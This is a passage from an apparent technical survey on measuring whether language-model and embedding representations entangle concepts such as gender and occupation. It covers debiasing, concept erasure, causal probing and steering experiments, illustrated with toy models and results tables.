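The argument from residual predictiveness became prominent in work on word embeddings, the fixed word vectors that methods such as word2vec produce. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) looked for a gender direction in a word2vec embedding trained on Google News. They computed the differences between the vectors in ten word pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father", and took the direction that explained most of the variation among these differences. The average absolute cosine between this direction and the vectors for 327 occupation words was 0.08.

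"Hard debiasing" subtracts the gender component from the vector of every word that should be neutral and rescales the result to length 1. It then adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that each neutral word is equally far from both. After this, "nurse" has exactly zero projection on the gender direction.

Bolukbasi and colleagues knew that gender could also affect the relations among gender-neutral words. In the original embedding, "receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football", and by their measure the gender direction accounted for 67 per cent of its similarity to "softball". After debiasing, "receptionist" was no longer among the five occupations nearest the softball end of the softball–football scale, but "bookkeeper" still was. They also noted that some words that lean toward the same gender are associated for other reasons, as "mathematician" and "geometry"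 are.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, measured how much of the gender association remained in the hard-debiased embedding and in a version of GloVe trained to concentrate gender in one coordinate, which the user can then discard. They labelled each neutral word as male or female by its projection on the gender direction in the original embedding, then tested whether they could still recover the label from the debiased vectors.

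| Test | word2vec, original | word2vec, debiased | GloVe, standard | GloVe, gender-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement of two automatic clusters with the labels, 1,000 most gendered words | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Accuracy of a classifier trained on 1,000 words and tested on 4,000 others | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Correlation between a profession's original leaning and its number of male-leaning neighbours | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

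Debiasing changed these numbers only modestly. Removing one direction out of 300 leaves the similarity between most pairs of words nearly the same, so "nurse" moves away from "she" but stays close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg concluded that the methods mostly hide the bias.

Their evidence supports that conclusion, but it does not show that the embedding entangles gender with occupation. Hard debiasing removes the whole component along the estimated gender direction from neutral words, so the classifier cannot be using a remnant of it. Other explanations remain possible. The labels were based on the removed coordinate, and the classifier recovered them from the remaining dimensions, as one can recover the sign of g from o in the invented model. Words about care or sport would produce this result if they were correlated with gender. The estimated gender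 direction could also have been inaccurate, since it rests on ten word pairs whose differences are not parallel, as Bolukbasi and colleagues noted. The classifier was non-linear, so it could have used a gender code spread over several dimensions. The tests also used only the most strongly gendered words, whose labels are easiest to guess.

### Breaking the common cause

A better measurement would remove the correlation before measuring what is left. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* does this with its artificial distribution. In practice, this means adding the part of one context's vector that lies in the concept's subspace to the remainder of another context's vector, then having the model predict the next word from the sum.

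In the invented model, knowing o in the correlated contexts gives 0.28 bits of information about gender, out of a possible 1 bit. Recombination pairs each context's gender coordinate with a randomly drawn occupation coordinate. The choice between a male and a female word depends only on the gender coordinate, so the occupation coordinate now gives 0 bits. The measure is therefore correct for a model with exact, separate directions.

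The paper applied the measure to singular and plural verbs in GPT-2 and Llama 2, to grammatical gender in a French GPT-2, and to opinions about aspects of restaurants such as the food and the noise. The erasure ratio, which is 1 if the rest of the vector contains no information about the concept, averaged 0.64. The encapsulation ratio, which is 1 if the concept's subspace contains all the information about the concept, averaged 0.50.

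The erasure ratio can also be computed on the model's ordinary contexts, with the correlation left in:

| Concept and model | Erasure, ordinary contexts | Erasure, recombined parts |
|---|---|---|
| Verb number, GPT-2 large | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Verb number, Llama 2 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Grammatical gender, French GPT-2 | 0.49 | 0.57 |

For the restaurant concepts, the ordinary ratio was typically far lower than the recombined ratio. Correlation therefore explains much of the apparent leftover information about restaurants, but almost none of it about verb number in Llama 2.

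Recombining the two parts removes any correlation between them when the measurement is made, but if the subspace was estimated badly, the rest can still contain information about the concept. The paper's subspaces come from an erasure method fitted to ordinary text, with its correlations. If that method had removed (1, 0.6) in the invented model, the remainder o − 0.6g would still contain gender however often the parts were recombined. A language model could also encode the concept non-linearly, so that no single direction captures it. The paper acknowledges that its results do not distinguish between these two possibilities, and they do not rule out real overlap either.

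### Erasure as a statistical criterion

The erasure method from *LEACE* (2023), short for "least-squares concept erasure", counts a concept as erased when the vectors have zero covariance with the concept's label. For a concept with two values, this means the two groups have the same average vector. A linear classifier trained with a standard loss, as in logistic regression, then does no better than a constant guess. Among the linear edits that achieve this, with a constant shift allowed, the method uses the one that changes the vectors least.

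This criterion depends on labels in a population, not on interventions. When every vector's label is known, the method subtracts from each vector what a linear regression on the label predicts. In the invented model, the prediction is g × (1, 0.6), and subtracting it leaves a single coordinate, o − 0.6g.

| Context about a | Probability | Occupation coordinate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| female waiter | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
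| male actor | 0.4 | −1 | −0.4 |
| female actor | 0.1 | −1 | −1.6 |
| male waiter | 0.1 | 1 | 1.6 |

The women's average is now 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 1.6 = 0, and so is the men's. The erasure has met its criterion, but it has damaged the occupation coordinate. The two common kinds of context were 2 apart and are now 0.8 apart. If the coordinate also contains normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, accuracy at telling waiters from actors falls from 84 to 71 per cent.

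The values also still contain information about gender. All four are different, so without noise a non-linear classifier could recover gender perfectly. Logistic regression would return a constant, but even the cut-off at zero predicts gender with 80 per cent accuracy. Among waiters, the men now have higher values than the women, whereas the original occupation coordinate did not distinguish them.

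He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this conflict is unavoidable. As long as gender and occupation are correlated, one cannot erase all linear information about gender, keep a linear signal for occupation, and also leave no linear trace of gender within each occupation. Suppose that after erasure the average of some linear score depended only on occupation, and differed between waiters and actors. Since 80% of the women but only 20% of the men are waiters, the women's average would differ from the men's by 0.6 times the gap between the occupations. But erasure makes the women's and men's averages equal. So either the gap is zero and the score does not distinguish the occupations, or its average differs between men and women in the same occupation.

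He and colleagues tested this on embeddings of face photographs, using 85 pairs of attributes and four image models. In all four models, information about the erased attribute persisted among images with the same value of the other attribute. This comparison rules out the correlation between the two labelled attributes as an explanation, but not other correlated attributes. The erasure itself can also produce such differences, as it did among the waiters.

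Repeating the removal makes the damage worse. Kumar and colleagues studied iterative null-space projection, which trains a probe, deletes the direction it found, and repeats. They applied it to classifiers trained on examples with a single value of the unwanted concept, so the classifiers had no reason to use that concept. Ideally, the removal would not affect these classifiers. On a task about contradictions between sentences, the classifier fell to random guessing at every level of correlation between the concept and the task, except when the two were uncorrelated. On two Twitter tasks, where the concepts were the author's gender and race, accuracy fell below 60 per cent when the concept and the task were correlated.

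Stopping the removal early did not solve the problem. In an artificial dataset where the two labels agreed in 80 per cent of examples, Kumar and colleagues stopped when the classifier's accuracy began to drop. By then, changing the unwanted concept in the text shifted the classifier's output by about 25 per cent, more than before the removal. The classifiers did not use the concept at the start, so real overlap within the classifier cannot explain the drop. A drop in accuracy after a concept is removed is therefore not evidence that the model was using it.

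If a method removes all information about gender from the vectors, including non-linear information, they can predict occupation with at most 70 per cent accuracy. Any guess of occupation based on these vectors would be "waiter" equally often for women and men, say with probability t. When t is between 0.2 and 0.8, the guess can be right for at most t + 0.2 of the women, since only 20 per cent of them are actors, and for at most 0.2 + (1 − t) of the men. The average accuracy is then at most 0.7, and the maximum is lower for values of t outside this range. If t is 0.5, the guess would be "waiter" for only half of the women, although 80 per cent of them are waiters.

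### Results on occupational biographies

Much recent work tests erasure on Bias in Bios, a set of biographies labeled by gender and profession. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports how well classifiers predict each label after an erasure meant to give the vectors for men's and women's biographies the same distribution. The method's rank is the number of dimensions it keeps, and its number of kernels controls how flexibly it describes the distributions.

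| Rank | Kernels | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 64.1% | 70.2% |
| 200 | 10 | 56.8% | 68.5% |
| 50 | 1 | 58.1% | 57.8% |
| 50 | 10 | 54.0% | 54.2% |

From the top row to the bottom, gender accuracy falls by 10 points and profession accuracy by 16. Most of the drop in profession accuracy comes from keeping fewer dimensions, which discards information about professions whether or not it is related to gender, rather than from removing a correlated concept. At rank 200, matching the distributions more closely lowers gender accuracy by 7.3 points and profession accuracy by only 1.7.

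Later results also suggest that much of the loss was avoidable. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) compares methods at about 56 per cent gender accuracy, which is close to chance on this dataset. Its own method kept profession accuracy at about 74 per cent, while two versions of an earlier method, Obliviator, kept it at about 56 and 61 per cent. With vectors from a LLaMA model, its method kept about 81 per cent, against 66 to 74 per cent, though gender accuracy was also higher, at about 63 per cent. All the methods used the same dataset, so its correlation between gender and profession cannot explain the differences between them.

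These comparisons provide little evidence about how the language model represents the two concepts. Near-chance gender accuracy rules out remaining gender information that the chosen classifiers could find, whether it came from a bad direction or from additional dimensions. But the biographies are not balanced, so if gender accuracy stays high or profession accuracy falls, either correlation or real overlap between the concepts could be the reason.

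Another approach, used in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025), gives the vectors zero covariance with gender while keeping their covariance with profession unchanged. The paper reports that this tended to preserve profession accuracy better on Bias in Bios when gender and profession were strongly correlated. In the invented model, however, it would leave the same numbers as before, divided by 0.64. The average waiter and the average actor would again be 2 apart, but the noise would be larger in the same proportion, so the accuracy would still be 71 per cent. More generally, according to He and colleagues, linear classifiers retrained without regularisation make the same predictions after either kind of erasure when the concept has two values. The reported gains therefore probably depend on regularisation or on classifiers that were not retrained.

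### When prediction itself is the harm

For some purposes, it does not matter why gender is predictable. Gonen and Goldberg were mainly concerned that a program screening job applications could learn to prefer men without being given applicants' gender, because the words in male applicants' résumés resemble those in the résumés of earlier successful applicants. If a program received only the occupation coordinate from the invented model and favoured actors, 80 per cent of the people it favoured would be men, even though the model's gender and occupation directions are orthogonal.

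The correct test for this harm uses the people the program will judge, because accuracy on a balanced set would be 50 per cent and the problem would not show. Here a statistical criterion such as zero covariance, or the stronger requirement of independence, fits the aim better than a causal one, and the loss of accuracy on occupation may be acceptable.

Privacy can call for a different standard. He and colleagues consider a hospital that shares embeddings of chest X-rays so that others can train programs to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. The embeddings may also reveal whether the patient had a chest tube, and thus a past invasive treatment. In their data, 88 per cent of images with a tube show a pneumothorax, against 11 per cent of those without. Given one random image with a tube and one without, someone who knew only the diagnoses could pick the one with the tube with a success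 rate of 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and ties count as half.

People who are entitled to know a patient's diagnosis can use it to infer whether the patient has a tube, and erasing information about the tube from the embeddings cannot prevent this. He et al. therefore count as leakage only what the embeddings add to the diagnosis. After ordinary linear erasure, an attacker with only the embeddings predicted the tube less accurately than one with only the diagnosis, so a standard audit would have approved the release. But among patients with the same diagnosis, the tube was still detectable from the embeddings.

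Their alternative erases the linear signal for the tube separately within each diagnosis. It recovered most of the accuracy that linear classifiers for pneumothorax had lost under ordinary erasure, and it kept leakage within a preset margin. In the invented model, this would mean erasing gender within each occupation. The occupation coordinate would stay intact, and gender could still be predicted with 80 per cent accuracy, the same as from occupation alone. A data custodian who is allowed to reveal occupations could accept that result, but it would not protect the women whom the screening program rejects.

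## Testing for entanglement by intervention

A classifier's accuracy at guessing gender from a model's vectors depends on the test texts. An intervention removes this dependence by changing the vector while keeping the text the same. To test whether a model entangles gender (W) with another concept Z, we can replace the embedding λ(x) of a context x with λ(x) + cλ̄_W for several strengths c, and measure the log-odds between two words that differ in Z but have the same gender. If Z is language, the words could be "king" and "roi", and then "queen" and "reine". The model entangles the two concepts if the log-odds for either pair changes with c.

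### What the theorem guarantees

Park and colleagues prove that an exact steering direction passes this test for every separable concept that has a direction of its own. Write Y(w,0) and Y(w,1) for two words with the same value w of W and different values of Z. After the intervention,

log [P(Y(w,1)) / P(Y(w,0))] = α(λ + cλ̄_W)ᵀγ̄_Z = αλᵀγ̄_Z + αc λ̄_Wᵀγ̄_Z.

The last term is zero because the steering direction of W is orthogonal to the direction of any concept causally separable from W. The log-odds of Z therefore stay the same at every steering strength. For two words that differ in gender, the last term contains λ̄_Wᵀγ̄_W, which is positive, so female words become more likely relative to their male counterparts.

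In practice, researchers steer with an estimate, Σ⁻¹γ̄_W. This estimate can fail the test if the word pairs used to compute γ̄_W differ in more than gender, if the separable concepts are correlated across the vocabulary, or if Z has no exact direction.

The theorem fixes the log-odds of Z among words of the same gender. It does not fix how often each value of Z occurs overall. Suppose that a model could continue a text in English or French, and that "friend" has a word projection of 0 on gender, "ami" −1 and "amie" 1. Steering towards female at strength 1 changes the probabilities as follows:

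| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| friend | 50% | 39% |
| ami | 25% | 7% |
| amie | 25% | 53% |

The share of French words rises from 50 to 61 per cent, although the log-odds of "roi" against "king" do not change. The share rises because French has a female word for "friend", which the intervention makes more likely, while English has only the neutral "friend".

A correlation between the concepts has a similar effect. In the invented German hospitals, before the text reveals the scene, the model gives a probability of 34 per cent each to "Pflegerin" (female nurse) and "Arzt" (male doctor), and 16 per cent each to "Pfleger" (male nurse) and "Ärztin" (female doctor). Nurses therefore make up 68 per cent of the women and 32 per cent of the men. If a steering direction raises the share of women from 50 to 90 per cent and leaves both of those figures unchanged, the overall share of nurses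 still rises from 50 to 64 per cent. Someone who counted only words for nurses would conclude that the model entangles gender with occupation, but a comparison within each gender would find no side effect.

### The king and queen experiment

Park and colleagues ran the test on LLaMA-2 with the words "king", "queen", "King" and "Queen", which differ in gender and capitalisation. They had ChatGPT-4 write sentence fragments that "king" should complete and kept the 15, including "Long live the", for which "king" was LLaMA-2's top prediction. They steered along each of their 27 concepts, at strengths from 0 to 0.4, and recorded the log-odds of "queen" against "king" and of "King" against "king".

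Steering along male⇒female raised the log-odds of "queen" but didn't change those of "King". Steering along lower⇒upper had the opposite effect, and steering along French⇒Spanish changed neither. The theorem predicts all three results.

The 15 contexts do not amount to 15 tests, however. Adding cλ̄_C to the final context embedding, where C is the steered concept, changes the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by

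c λ̄_Cᵀ(γ(queen) − γ(king)),

and x does not appear in this expression. The shift is the same in every context, so one could compute it from the word vectors without running the model on any text. The experiment therefore shows how three word vectors lie relative to 27 directions. If "king" and "queen" were among the 11 word pairs behind the male⇒female direction, part of the rise for "queen" is also built in. And the absence of side effects is weak evidence, because in 4,096 dimensions a direction made of noise would hardly change the log-odds of "King" against "king" either.

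The experiment also tested only part of the theorem. Neither of the two recorded log-odds involves "Queen", so the experiment did not check whether steering gender leaves capitalisation unchanged among female words.

The contexts do matter for the ranking of the whole vocabulary, which Park and colleagues list for three of them. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the five likeliest tokens under male⇒female steering were:

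| Rank | Strength 0 | Strength 0.2 | Strength 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | king | her | woman |
| 2 | monarch | monarch | queen |
| 3 | member | member | female |
| 4 | her | woman | her |
| 5 | person | queen | member |

"Queen" overtakes "king", as intended, but "monarch" and "person" also drop off the list, and the most likely word no longer names a ruler. For the prompt "The prince matured and eventually became the", "leader" drops off the list and "wife" appears. These changes do not contradict the theorem, which does not cover the odds of "monarch" against "woman". Park, Nief and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which steering should keep the probability of neutral words fixed. By that standard, the loss of "monarch" would count as a side effect.

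None of the 27 concepts is an occupation, so the experiment does not test gender against occupation. Testing this at the final layer would take very little computation, because the result does not depend on the context. For "waiter" and "actor", if both are single tokens, the theorem predicts that λ̄_Wᵀ(γ(waiter) − γ(actor)) is zero. The theorem does not cover "nurse" and "doctor", but the standard for neutral words still requires a value of zero for them. A positive value of λ̄_Wᵀ(γ(nurse) − γ(doctor)) would mean that steering towards female raises the odds of "nurse" against "doctor" by the same factor in every context. The value would never be exactly zero, so one would have to compare it with the values for many random pairs of words.

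### Steering features in the middle of a model

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested several concepts at once and varied how strongly two of them were correlated. They steered with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's internal vector as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and rebuild the vector from that list. Each number in the list is called a feature and ideally tracks one concept.

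They generated 382,459 training sentences from a grammar, so they knew the voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other) of each one. For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is an active, present-tense, positive science sentence. To correlate two values, such as science and positive sentiment, they included extra sentences that had both. They then trained autoencoders of several designs on the vectors that two open models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, compute for these sentences.

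The features looked well separated by the usual measures. Most predicted only one concept, although each concept was spread over about ten features. Mueller and colleagues then set the feature most correlated with each concept value to five times its highest value in the training data, rebuilt the vector and ran the rest of the model. They used a probe on the final layer to measure how the log-odds of every concept value changed.

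Steering raised the intended value, but it also changed many unrelated ones. Mueller and colleagues summarise this as selectivity, which is the size of the effect on the target divided by the summed sizes of the effects on all values of the other concepts. The averages for three designs were:

| Autoencoder | Pythia, correlation 0.1 | Pythia, correlation 0.9 | Gemma, correlation 0.1 | Gemma, correlation 0.9 |
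|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Sparse shift | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

A feature with a selectivity of 0.29 has side effects that add up to about 3.4 times its intended effect. These are spread over seven to nine other values, so a typical side effect is between two fifths and half the size of the intended one, which is still large for a feature that appears to track a single concept.

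Raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.9 had no consistent effect on selectivity, which increased in four of the six comparisons and fell in two. However, Mueller and colleagues varied the correlation only in the sentences used to train the autoencoders. They did not change the language models, which had already been trained. The experiment therefore tests whether correlated data impair the autoencoders. Testing whether a language model trained on correlated text is more likely to entangle the concepts would require training several language models on texts with different correlations.

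The side effects at a correlation of 0.1 could have several causes. The feature may mix concepts, and so may the probe, although Mueller and colleagues checked that probes for one concept were at chance on the others. The features could also be separate, with later layers computing one concept from the other. For example, if scientific text in the model's original training data was mostly neutral in tone, steering the middle layer towards science could lead later layers to represent a neutral tone. The probe also measures the overall log-odds of a concept, which can change, as they did for the German nurses, even if nothing changes at a fixed value of the steered concept.

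Mueller and colleagues also steered two features together. The effect was almost exactly the sum of the two separate effects, with an R² (the share of variation that the sum explains) between 0.98 and 1. They call such features disjoint and stress that disjoint features can still each affect many concepts. This is possible because the softmax rule makes log-odds linear in the context embedding at the final layer, so the effects of any two steps there add exactly, even if each step changes both gender and royalty.

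### Cosines between fitted vectors

Erogullari and colleagues measure entanglement without an intervention. They fit a vector to each concept in an image classifier and score each concept as 1 minus the average absolute cosine between its vector and the vectors of the other concepts. A score of 1 means the vector is orthogonal to all the others, which they treat as perfect disentanglement.

This measure can disagree with the intervention test in both directions. Recall that in the transformed toy model the exact steering directions are (1, −1) for gender and (0, 1) for royalty, and that steering with the concept direction of gender, (1, 0), also changes royalty. The cosines rank the two vectors for gender the other way round:

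| Vector for gender | Cosine with (0, 1) | Change in "queen" against "king" | Change in "king" against "man" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | −0.71 | 2 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 2 | 2 |

By its cosine, the exact vector (1, −1) would count as highly entangled with royalty, and (1, 0) as perfectly disentangled.

Erogullari and colleagues also steered with their vectors, and these results are more informative than the cosines. They used a generative model that turns a portrait into a vector and back. Adding the ordinary fitted vector for "necktie" gave the person a necktie, but also a moustache or glasses. The vector fitted with a penalty for overlap added the necktie and changed the rest of the face much less. The comparison uses selected pictures, so it does not show how often the correction works.

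A second experiment measured the damage. The researchers added a timestamp to 40 per cent of the training photographs of blond people and to 0.5 per cent of the others, so that a classifier for blond hair would learn to rely on it. A white box appeared in half of the photographs with a timestamp and in a tenth of those without. They then removed the timestamp's direction from the classifier's vectors. When they used the ordinary fitted vector as that direction, accuracy improved slightly on photographs with a timestamp but fell sharply on clean ones. When they used the corrected vector, the classifier did well on both.

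Erogullari and colleagues used the same classifier in both cases and changed only the vector they removed. Much of the damage therefore came from the estimated vector, which included other concepts because of correlations in the photographs, and a cleaner removal from the classifier was possible. This conclusion depends on the accuracies after the intervention, because the right angle between the corrected vectors would not have been enough to support it.

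The correction worked here, but a penalty for non-zero dot products is only suitable if the right directions are roughly orthogonal in the coordinates the network happens to use. In the transformed toy model, the penalty would push the estimates away from the exact steering directions, (1, −1) and (0, 1).

### Does recognising new combinations require right angles?

A theoretical argument suggests that some models must end up with orthogonal directions in their own coordinates. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, consider models that turn an image into a vector, from which simple classifiers read off concepts. They ask what the vectors must look like if classifiers trained on some combinations of concepts are to work on all of them. For concepts with two values each, the argument has these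 premises:

1. Every combination of values has an image, and the classifiers are linear.
2. Gradient descent on the usual cross-entropy loss trains the classifiers. If a linear boundary can separate the examples, this training tends towards the boundary that is furthest from the nearest examples.
3. Each combination has a region of the vector space in which the classifiers give the right answer for all its concepts (divisibility).
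4. Classifiers trained on any permitted selection of combinations are correct on every combination (transferability).
5. Classifiers trained on different permitted selections give every image the same probabilities (stability).

Uselis and colleagues prove the result for two sets of permitted selections. The first contains every selection of one more than half of all the combinations. Each selection in the second consists of one combination and all those that differ from it in a single concept. In both cases, it follows that each image's vector is a sum of one part per concept, and that the steps that change different concepts are orthogonal.

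An invented example shows what goes wrong when the directions for two concepts are not orthogonal. Suppose the vectors for pictures of waiters and actors are (0, 0) for a male waiter, (2, 0) for a female waiter, (1.5, 2) for a male actor and (3.5, 2) for a female actor. Each vector is the sum of a gender part and a job part, but the change from male to female, (2, 0), is not orthogonal to the change from waiter to actor, (1.5, 2). With two concepts, the permitted selections are any three of the four combinations.

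| Combination left out of training | Learned rule for "female" | Answer for the male actor |
|---|---|---|
| Female actor | 4x − 3y > 4 | Male (correct) |
| Male actor | x > 1 | Female (wrong) |

If the job step were (0, 2), at right angles to the gender step, both selections would give the rule x > 1, which is correct for all four pictures.

The argument requires that the concepts can be freely combined, but not that they are statistically independent. It would not apply to English⇒French and English⇒Russian, because transferability would have no meaning for the missing combination. Uselis and colleagues state that they make no assumption about how the concept values are distributed, and their premises require training data in which the concepts are dependent. For example, gender and job cannot be independent in a selection that includes male waiters and female actors but no male actors.

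The frequencies of the combinations don't matter either, because the boundary in premise 2 depends only on the positions of the nearest examples. A thousand pictures of female waiters at the same point have the same effect on the boundary as one. This is true in the limit of very long training, but real training stops earlier, when frequent combinations still have more influence, so strong correlations could matter more in practice than in the proof.

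If the premises hold, moving a vector along the gender step leaves the classifier for occupation unchanged, so the model passes the intervention test. But one premise, stability, requires identical probabilities from every permitted selection, and Uselis and colleagues describe it as an idealisation. The proof also fixes the image vectors and retrains only the classifiers, whereas a language model learns its context embeddings and word vectors together. Any invertible change of coordinates leaves the language model's predictions the same, so the theorem doesn't imply that its directions are orthogonal under the ordinary dot product.

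Measurements on existing image models partly fit the conclusion. Uselis and colleagues examined models from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families on three sets of images. A sum of one part per concept explained between 40 and 60 per cent of the variation in the whitened vectors, against 12 to 42 per cent for a random baseline. The average cosine between steps for different concepts was about 0.1, compared with 0.32 in an untrained model. Models whose vectors were closer to such a sum were also better at recognising new combinations of concepts, but this correlation across models could reflect some general difference in quality. The results also show that models can recognise many new combinations when their vectors have only approximately this structure.

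### Effects through generated text

An intervention can clearly change a single prediction but have little effect on the text a model generates. Marinov and colleagues steered Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Llama-3-8B along their language contrasts and other concepts, at strengths from 0 to 1. The log-odds of the target words moved fairly steadily in the expected direction. Control over the generated text was limited and depended heavily on tokenisation and context, though they give no figures for this result.

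The two findings are compatible. If "house" has a probability of 50 per cent and "maison" 0.01 per cent, a step that raises the log-odds of "maison" over "house" by 3 multiplies those odds by 20, and the model still chooses "maison" only about once in 500 times. Even if the model writes one French word, the rest of the text is still in English, which makes English likelier for the next word. These shifts also don't test separability as Marinov and colleagues define it, since that depends on how steering one concept affects the others.

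Generated text can also exaggerate a side effect. Suppose that a model continues "The new employee said that", and a researcher steers only the choice of pronoun, from "he" towards "she". The model then goes on without further steering and eventually names the employee's job. Take the figures from the invented society, where 2 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women are nurses, and assume that the model's text reflects them. If steering raises the probability of "she" from 50 to 90 per cent, the share of nurses rises from 11 per cent to

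0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 2% = 18.2%.

Adding "she" to the context would make "nurse" more likely even if the directions for gender and occupation were exactly orthogonal. A model should make this shift if it accurately predicts text that associates nurses with women. Because the context has changed, the shift is not evidence of entanglement.

The cause of the shift is easy to identify if the researcher changes only the final context embedding, and only for the pronoun. That vector determines only the next word, so any change in later words must come through the text. The cause is harder to identify if the researcher steers at every word or in a middle layer, because the intervention can then affect later words directly.

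One can then separate the two effects by forcing the text. Insert "he" or "she" by hand, run the model with and without steering in each case, and record the share of nurses when it names the job. In the table, steering in the overlapping model multiplies the odds of "nurse" by 2.5:

| | Unsteered | Steered, separate directions | Steered, overlapping directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text contains "he" | 2% | 2% | 5% |
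| Text contains "she" | 20% | 20% | 38% |
| Model chooses the pronoun | 11% | 18% | 35% |

The difference between the first two rows shows the effect of the pronoun. The differences between columns within either row show the effect of steering when the context is fixed. The bottom row combines both effects, and it is the only row that a researcher sees after steering a model and counting the jobs in its stories. With overlapping directions, 7 points of the rise from 11 to 35 per cent come from the pronoun alone and the other 17 from the overlap.

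The rest of the text also has to be the same. If the model writes freely, it may mention a name, a husband or a dress before the job, and each of these carries information about gender. The safest test is therefore to take one finished passage, stop just before the job title, and compare the log-odds of "nurse" and "doctor" with and without steering. Steering towards female in a passage that says "he" is an unusual combination for the model, so passages with "she" and with no pronoun are worth testing too. Mueller and colleagues steered on finished sentences, so the side effects they found cannot have come through generated words.
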